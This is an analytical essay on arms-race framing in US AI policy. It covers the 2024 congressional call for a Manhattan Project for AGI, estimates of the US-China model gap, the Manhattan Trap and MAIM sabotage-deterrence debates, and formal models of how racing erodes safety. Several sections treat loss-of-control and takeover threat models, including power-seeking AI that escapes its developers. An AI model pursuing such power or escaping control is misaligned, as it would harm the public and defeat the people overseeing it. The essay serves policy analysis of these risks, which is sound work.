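# Arms-race framing and the speed of AI deployment: the case for and against a Manhattan Project for AGI

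## The race framing and the call for a Manhattan Project

American officials and AI companies often describe artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China. The strong version of this view, called arms-race framing, treats AI development as a contest between nations in which coming second is a security disaster. Based on this view, an advisory commission of the US Congress called in November 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AGI, a state-funded, top-priority national programme to build artificial general intelligence before a rival does. The name comes from the wartime American effort that produced the atomic bomb. Critics say the framing is itself harmful because it gives governments and companies a reason to deploy powerful systems before they know how to make them safe.

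### Building a model and deploying it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Policy documents often conflate the two, although a country with a cheap supply of skilled digital workers is in a different position from one with a machine that can plan better than any military's general staff. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time.

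Deployment means putting a model into use, whether by its developer, a government or the public. Safeguards are technical and organisational measures that prevent or limit harm from a model, including testing, monitoring, security against theft, and filters that stop the model from helping to make a weapon. A brake is any outside or internal check that can delay or stop deployment, such as a law, liability for damage, an audit, or a company's own rule against releasing a model until its filters work.

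How fast a developer builds a model depends on chips, electricity, data and researchers, while how fast it deploys the model depends on customers, how much risk the developer will accept and any constraints on release. A company can finish a model and hold it back for months while it trains the next one. The two speeds affect each other, since sales pay for later training and a lab can use its own models to write code and run experiments. Still, delaying release by a month need not delay research by a month, and arguments about the race often confuse the two speeds. Racing advocates mostly fear that a rival will build AGI first, but constraints on release act on deployment.

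### Arms race, innovation race, security dilemma

The word "race" also covers several different situations. In an arms race, states accumulate weapons against each other and each judges its own stock by the rival's, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. In an innovation race, competitors try to win a prize by reaching a discovery or a product first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in trying to land a person on the Moon. A security dilemma can arise even if nobody wants a contest, because one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union built missile interceptors around Moscow. American planners worried that their deterrent would no longer get through, so they put several warheads on each missile, which left Moscow no safer than before.

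AI fits none of these neatly. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity. It expected many separate military contests over particular algorithms, some involving armed groups as well as states, rather than a single contest between two powers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took the race to the Moon as its model and called for the United States to win the AI race as it had won the space race. A Lawfare analysis objects that the space race had an obvious end point and AI has none, and that weapons developed in one country have historically spread fast to others able to build them.

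AI Impacts, a research group, asks whether the incentives really have the structure of a race. Many people may be building AI very fast even though speed isn't the best choice for a selfish developer. If speeding up raises a developer's own chance of disaster enough, it is a mistake whatever the others do. This matters because people use "we have to win" to excuse great harm to others and to give up on coordination. Both excuses fail if the incentives don't reward racing, even if everyone is racing.

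### From academic warning to federal recommendation

Warnings about the race framing predate the policy. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in late 2017, treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. Either could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. The paper acknowledged signs of a real race, since companies were already fighting over a small pool of talent and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. But it asked researchers to look for other ways of describing the technology that would make cooperation easier. In June 2018, the investor Ian Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism* that progress in machine learning would unsettle relations between states.

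By 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and said this view had become common in national capitals. It argued that the arms-race framing misjudged the risks from AI and created new ones.

All this concerned AI in general. The idea that a single AI system could justify a national crash programme gained ground in 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI within a few years, followed by a government project to build superintelligence. Five months later the idea reached Congress.

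### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade and economic ties with China. The Commission can advise but not legislate or spend. All twelve members voted to submit its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which it published on 19 November with 32 recommendations. Its first recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI.

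The Commission defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every kind of mental work, and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" ("usurp" in early copies). The first part describes AGI in the usual sense, but the second comes close to superintelligence, so it is hard to tell at what point the programme would have reached its goal.

The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX Rating" to items in what it called the AI ecosystem. DX is the highest grade in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires suppliers to fill certain government orders ahead of others. According to *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, the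 rating would not let the government seize private assets, but would put it first in line for every Nvidia chip, capacity in commercial data centres, the models of any company doing AGI research, and mundane things like industrial transformers. The newsletter describes this as close to command-and-control power over whatever the project needs.

Both actions would speed up the building of AGI, but neither sets any conditions for using it, as critics soon pointed out. None of the 32 recommendations deals with AI safety, with testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, or with alignment, the work of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Elsewhere, the commissioners asked for an investigation of safety certificates for Chinese consumer products and medical devices, and they wanted the American space industry to innovate quickly "while maintaining safety as a top priority". The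 AGI recommendation has no such clause. The omission may not mean much in a passage of little more than a hundred words, and nothing in the passage forbids safeguards. But it ties the pace of the work to "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership" and gives no other goal that might justify going slower.

Critics objected just as much to how thinly the recommendation was argued. Hyperdimensional found the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, even though one chapter covers competition over AI in some detail, and suspected that the recommendation was a trial balloon. The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". The report left basic questions unanswered, including whether the leading companies would have to merge, whether their many foreign employees could work on the project, whether the military would ever release the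 finished system to the public, and whether the United States would even win a contest of central direction against a state that can build power stations faster. These faults in the document don't refute the idea. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Commissioner Michael Kuiken did give a reason at a hearing, which was that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China built AGI first.

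The Commission has since turned to other priorities. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) called for a national goal in quantum computing, "Quantum First" by 2030, and tighter control of advanced chips. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI production, from silicon wafers to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission now wants restrictions on Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) that would slow their deployment in the United States. Anyone using them in critical infrastructure, national security work or other sensitive settings would first need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit.

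### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Apollo alternative

Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the comparison about three months after the 2024 report, on a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which dates from the original Manhattan Project. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said on 28 February 2025, according to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, and he called it critical that the United States win this race too. The U.S. Department of Energy's statement *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) shows how easily the vocabulary shifts. Wright spoke of a "global AI race", while Congressman Chuck Fleischmann wanted to win the "AI Arms Race". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called close work with the government essential.

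Wright meant something rather different from the Commission's proposal. He was promoting nuclear power for data centres, and the event that day gave more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories access to commercial models. Nobody announced a secret programme or set AGI as the target. The White House drew the same wartime comparison in November 2025 for the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research. So "Manhattan Project" in American AI policy may mean a plan to build AGI first or little more than urgency and federal support, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

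*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes the best-developed alternative, which keeps the large budget but takes the Apollo programme as its model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so this criticism comes from within the national-security world. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Apollo was public and civilian and left behind technologies with many uses, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single use.

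Chessen and Martell base their case on the claim that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful across countless fields, rather than a "wonder weapon" that is decisive simply because it exists. If so, a country gains most by spreading AI through its economy, and people will adopt only what they trust. They point to nuclear power, which by their count caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but still lost public trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also doubt that the United States would outbuild China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. An Apollo-style programme would pay for civilian uses, research outside the dominant technical approach, shared data, energy supply, safety and security research, and diplomacy with China to avoid escalation.

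This answers the complaint about safety more directly than the one about racing. Openness makes mistakes easier to see, but it doesn't remove the pressure of a schedule. Chessen and Martell still want American dominance in AI, and Apollo was itself a race against a rival, with a deadline. Three of its astronauts died in a launch-pad fire during a test in January 1967.

### The two arguments

The argument for racing has three premises and a conclusion:

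1. The rival is racing. China is trying to build AGI first and will carry on whatever the United States does.
2. The first to arrive gains a lasting advantage, meaning a lead large and durable enough that rivals cannot undo it by catching up, copying or sabotage.
3. Brakes cost decisive time. The delay they cause is long enough to change who arrives first.
4. So the United States should loosen them.

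Kuiken's "perpetual" disadvantage is the second premise. An extreme version is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, racing advocates want a national project to build an AI system that would confer one. The argument needs all three premises. If China is not racing, or if a lead lasts only months, a delay does much less harm. The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that weaker brakes would do less harm than coming second. Someone who accepts only the first two premises can ask for money, chips and power while leaving every brake in place, and the Commission's own text goes no further than that.

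Another argument for speed does not depend on gaining a lasting advantage. Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that the danger lies mostly in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another. She concludes that faster development could make relations more stable.

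The critics' argument starts from the framing and its effects at home:

1. The framing makes losing look worse than an unsafe win.
2. Companies and governments that see things this way take less care.
3. The framing justifies removing brakes.
4. Close ties between the government and the largest AI firms stop the state from acting as a check.
5. So deployment outruns safeguards.

Miles Brundage, in the same Perry World House collection, argues that rapid AGI development is already driving developers to cut corners. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a group of Cambridge essays arguing that the arms-race framing, whether or not it was accurate to begin with, can bring about the race it describes and narrow politicians' choices.

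These steps depend on one another less than the premises for racing do, so the argument is hard to refute but easy to prove only in part. An official may invoke China while cutting a rule that industry lobbying would have ended anyway. Even without a government check, a company may hold back a faulty model because it fears lawsuits or losing customers. In that case the conclusion fails, even though talk of a race is widespread.

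The two arguments are compatible. China could be racing, the advantage from winning could be real, and the race could still lead to an unsafe release. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also give reason to fear it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, then a rival about to lose has reason to consider war. They add two more dangers, loss of control over the system and damage to liberal democracy. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would do better to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

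## The case for arriving first, and whether a lead would last

Racing is worthwhile only if the winner gains a lasting advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a milder case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits with countries that supported it. The result might be an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States had no equal. Katzke and Futerman cite both men as advocates of the race.

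### What a lead could buy

The argument is strongest when it concerns safety as well as power. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so keeping it from an authoritarian government would protect people far outside the United States. A leading country could also bargain, and he wanted Washington to use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Most importantly, a lead gives a country time. A country two years ahead can pause for a year to work on alignment and still arrive first, while a country level with its rival would fall behind if it paused for even a month. Aschenbrenner called this the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) examines that passage closely. On this view, someone who worries about safety should want to move quickly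 now so that the country can afterwards slow down without losing its lead.

The plan works only if the lead is long enough to allow time for safety work, the leader uses the time that way, and no rival steals or wrecks the system first.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of how many months China trails the United States have been fairly steady. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Through December 2025, the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026)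 reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on copying put pressure on Chinese labs.

Percentage estimates make the US and China look almost level. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which called the performance gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. According to Fudan University, that figure comes from a single benchmark, Arena, and compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the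 gap at around 3 percent.

CAISI's scores help to explain the disagreement:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly secret) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, secret) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
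| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

American and Chinese models look equal on tests that every good model nearly aces, but they differ on hard tests and on tests whose questions developers haven't seen. CAISI therefore treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Each extra 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, which gives the American model about twelve times the odds. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

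DeepSeek's model looks two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the competitors, but its figure deserves more weight because it fixed its list of tests in advance. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute later tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) also found a gap, with Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

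All these comparisons use released models, so a company with a stronger model in-house is further ahead than they show. Even so, public evidence suggests that the United States leads by well under a year, and it keeps that lead only if it continues to advance. If it paused for eight months to work on safety, its rival would catch up, though it could perhaps pause for two or three months and stay ahead.

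### How a lead leaks away

A follower can catch up in several ways that take far fewer resources than discovery. One is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires access to the stronger model, so a company that releases early to stay ahead also gives its rivals more to copy. A system that stays inside the lab is much harder to distil. Deploying quickly can therefore undermine a lead gained by building quickly, and a country that cared only about its lead would have some reason to release more slowly.

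Unreleased models can also be stolen. A finished model is a set of files, and whoever copies them has the product of the whole training effort. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, cites experts at RAND who judge that frontier companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. Katzke and Futerman add that strict isolation may put off the best researchers, and that it concentrates the work in a few places that an enemy could attack at once. The original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite wartime secrecy.

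Open release also makes a lead harder to keep. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A laboratory that falls behind can build on an open-weight model instead of its own last version. According to DW (2026), Chinese firms in particular have built their strategy on open models that are "good enough", partly because American export controls keep the best chips from them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions against a changing group of dozens in China, so an American project that outran DeepSeek would still have to compete with the others.

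Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running the systems. A country with a stolen model and a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies. Having more computing power is probably the best remaining hope for a lasting advantage, but that advantage depends on chip supply and security against theft, and a company improves neither by testing its models less.

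### Who would spend it

Several American companies share the lead over China. The leading company's closest American rivals are much less than eight months behind it, and if it pauses alone, they will pass it. A merged national project would solve that problem, which is a point in favour of the Manhattan Project model, but somebody in the government would then have to order the pause. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about alignment. Aschenbrenner's plan also required China to refrain from a preventive war, and then either to give in to American pressure or to be defeated in an attack with bearable losses.

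Advocates can reply that a few months may be enough. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation builds the next one faster, and Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead equals almost six years of ordinary progress. That preserves the military value of a short lead but not the plan for using it, because the leader can't use the same month both to pull away and to check that its systems are safe.

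### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman warn that a state losing the race to superintelligence has reason to consider war. Their argument holds only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. The gain in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could match gradual gains, and it would have to defeat a nuclear-armed state's ability to strike back.

The rival's options put the United States in a dilemma. If the project leaks, the rival can copy it and the lead disappears. If it doesn't leak, the rival has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the work is complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the same argument, describes China's choice as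 one between permanent subordination and military action.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack a project that is ahead. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no reason to. The project might stay secret, though its electricity use and the movements of its researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might think it has a fair chance of winning, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. This last possibility most weakens the case for using a lead to work on safety, because a lead big enough to allow that work invites attack, and one too small to provoke an attack leaves almost no time for it.

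The risk of losing control also grows with the advantage a system would provide, because one that can overwhelm armies would be especially dangerous if control failed. The sudden leap in capability that would make it decisive would also leave little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower Congress and the courts as easily as a foreign army.

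A government might race even if it believes it could lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American leadership that puts the chance of this at 10 percent, but sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear the same reasoning and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". But if restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely, the 20 percent could fall below 10, and building would then be the worse choice.

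That is the basis for calling the situation a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If their table is read to match their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 10*p* and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, which takes very little trust. But the numbers are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, restraint would be better only if the rival were more likely than not to hold back. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even for a mild preference for mutual restraint. This is true in the sense that mutual restraint remains stable once both sides expect it, but it becomes much harder to reach.

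The argument applies only to people who think getting AGI first would give a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a modest advantage can dismiss the danger of attack, but also loses most of the reason to hurry.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, reach a similar warning with fewer assumptions. They argue that the United States might race and lose, that the race might cause a war, and that humans might lose control of the resulting AI. The first risk alone won't persuade advocates of racing, who will reply that staying out guarantees defeat. That reply works only if China is already racing, which Rendall and colleagues doubt.

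They are less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman. Leaders may keep treating superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to picture either country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could produce a similar crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for one. War could also start without a deliberate plan to stop a project. Analysts cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides may enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that thinks it is falling behind may hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

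Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the new risk, since earlier weapons had no aims of their own. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. An opinion survey is weak evidence about machines that don't exist yet, but it counts against the assumption that whoever builds AGI first will control it. A race also makes it harder to be careful.

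### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage can create stability by deterring states from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They present MAIM more as a description of how states will behave than as a call to attack. If they are right, a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke rivals into stopping it.

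Nuclear deterrence rests on everyone understanding that a nuclear attack will bring a nuclear reply. Sabotage has no trigger that clear. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that deterrence by sabotage needs some level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. A software breakthrough might come too quickly or leave no visible sign. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect far less clarity about the rules of engagement than in the Cuban missile crisis. Karl Mueller's essay for Perry World House adds that victims may not know who carried out a covert attack, which makes retaliation hard to threaten.

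A further objection is that the security states would naturally adopt to prevent theft, which any lasting lead requires, would also remove the milder forms of deterrence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suppose that projects become highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Rivals could then threaten them only with missiles, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

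In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would do nothing while a rival built an insurmountable advantage. It says that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone plans for it, and that suitable stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects a race without interference, but it doesn't show that states would agree on the measures before the first crisis.

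### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, a political scientist, rejects the premise shared by the racing argument and the Manhattan Trap. In his essay for Perry World House, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country with a far larger economy than its rival could use its wealth to conquer it, but it can't do this to a rival that can destroy some of its cities, and AI-driven growth doesn't change this.

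To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly every enemy weapon or an almost perfect defence. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together in an operation that no one can rehearse. A rival could cheaply add decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the leading state ahead of time. Even if AI could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

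Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and that humans guessing at a superintelligence's methods may resemble gorillas guessing at ours. This has some force, but Fearon's case depends less on the limits of intelligence than on missing information, the need for physical hardware and the impossibility of testing. Those obstacles look especially serious for a country with only months to exploit its lead, because weapons need factories and training as well as ideas.

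Fearon concedes that AI could help in limited wars, for instance in a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects AI to make biological weapons easier for small groups to obtain, which a lead over China would do little to prevent. He offers no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims. If he is right, arriving first is worth less and a rival has less reason to attack, while the danger of losing control remains. But leaders may not believe him, and Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were impossible.

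### Speed as a source of stability

Sarah Kreps wants to shorten the uncertain wait for AGI. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and that rivals whose forecasts agreed would misread each other less.

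Her argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that key governments can see benchmark results and the scale of training, and she admits that transparency creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that discloses while its rival hides may end up worse off. A secret crash programme would shorten the wait for AGI but make it harder for governments to judge each other's progress. Kreps also expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, which makes the uncertain period long enough to be worth shortening. Brundage predicted in the same volume that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. There is less to gain from hurrying if his forecast is closer to the truth.

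### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year, or at most two, before its rivals. Its success would show everyone else that AGI is possible and roughly how to get there, so the rivals would start racing in earnest. The United States could hack their projects, seek approval to bomb them, license the technology to buy them off, or enjoy a year of extraordinary growth until they caught up. Gwern wants racing advocates to say which they would choose and why a real government would carry it out. He doesn't accept "ask the AGIs" as an answer, since the AGIs may only recommend one of the options their owners have already refused.

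The United States has held such a lead before, as the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. That monopoly lasted several times as long as any gap Epoch AI has recorded between American and Chinese models. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow while it lasted. Gwern considers this a genuine plan for keeping nuclear supremacy, but says it was never going to happen.

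## How a race changes the incentive to be careful

The critics' argument depends on the claim that people who see AI as a race take less care. This isn't obvious, because a developer who fears a disaster has good reason to prevent one however close its rivals are. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which sensible teams cut corners on safety anyway. The journal AI & Society published the paper in 2016, and several later models of an AI race build on it.

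### Two teams and a trade-off

Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

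A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The width μ sets how much ability counts compared with recklessness. When μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, but abilities often differ by several points. When μ is below 1, a team with no precautions always beats a completely safe one.

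Suppose that two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose the same *s*. Each then wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it gains something and loses something:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, which is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- Its system becomes more dangerous by ε in the half of cases where it was going to win anyway, so the expected loss is ε/2.

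A team stops benefiting from cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(2*e*). If this value is more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, which is the same result when *n* is two.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, both teams are completely safe and the risk of disaster is zero. Raising *e* to 1 cuts safety to one half and raises the risk to 50 percent. If μ then falls to 0.5, the risk rises to 75 percent. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, so neither gains anything from the added risk.

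### What race talk does to the numbers

Arms-race framing affects *e*. Calling second place a security disaster amounts to setting *e* close to 1. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's version of this claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an *e* above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

Talk of a neck-and-neck race changes μ, or at least what people believe about it. If everyone thinks the teams are almost equally capable, cutting precautions slightly looks like enough to win. This belief can do harm even if it is false, because teams choose their precautions based on what they believe.

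But this effect has a threshold. Two ignorant teams take no risks until 2*e* exceeds μ, so if ability matters enough, even the most hostile rhetoric won't change their behavior. The model also takes enmity as given, so it doesn't show whether speeches raise it or merely express hostility that officials already feel. And a high *e* may be correct. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead in AGI would end free government can accept the algebra and still want to race, though the algebra shows how much risk results when both sides think this way about each other.

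### More teams and more knowledge

When teams know nothing about capability, only the product of *e* and *n* matters. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

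This is another point in favour of a Manhattan Project, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend that groups merge. But merging companies into national projects may raise enmity. Suppose that five companies, some American and some Chinese, have a purely commercial enmity of 0.3. With μ = 1, the risk is 33 percent. Merging them into two projects at the same enmity removes the risk. If they become two national projects that each regard the other's success as a catastrophe, *e* is 1 and the risk is 50 percent, higher than before the merger.

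More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks for two teams:

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, because it expects to lose otherwise. Disaster therefore requires a weak winner, which is possible only if every team is weak. Adding teams makes that less likely, so if μ is large enough, extra teams make this version of the race safer.

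When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability. At that level, the follower gains nothing by dropping its own precautions to overtake. A leader whose margin is larger than *e* can therefore be completely safe. If the teams are equal, neither takes any precautions. This result is the clearest formal support for wanting a large lead, and it fits Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety.

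### How much a small edge is worth

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. A decisive race is usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases a state's chance of winning.

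Luck also changes the result about knowledge. Openness can show the states that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case both drop their precautions. For one set of values (μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), openness makes the race more dangerous when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. On these results, transparency helps as long as nobody thinks a small edge will decide the race, which qualifies Sarah Kreps's hope that a fast and transparent race would be stable. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the danger for the same reason, so race talk may affect *m* as well as *e* and μ.

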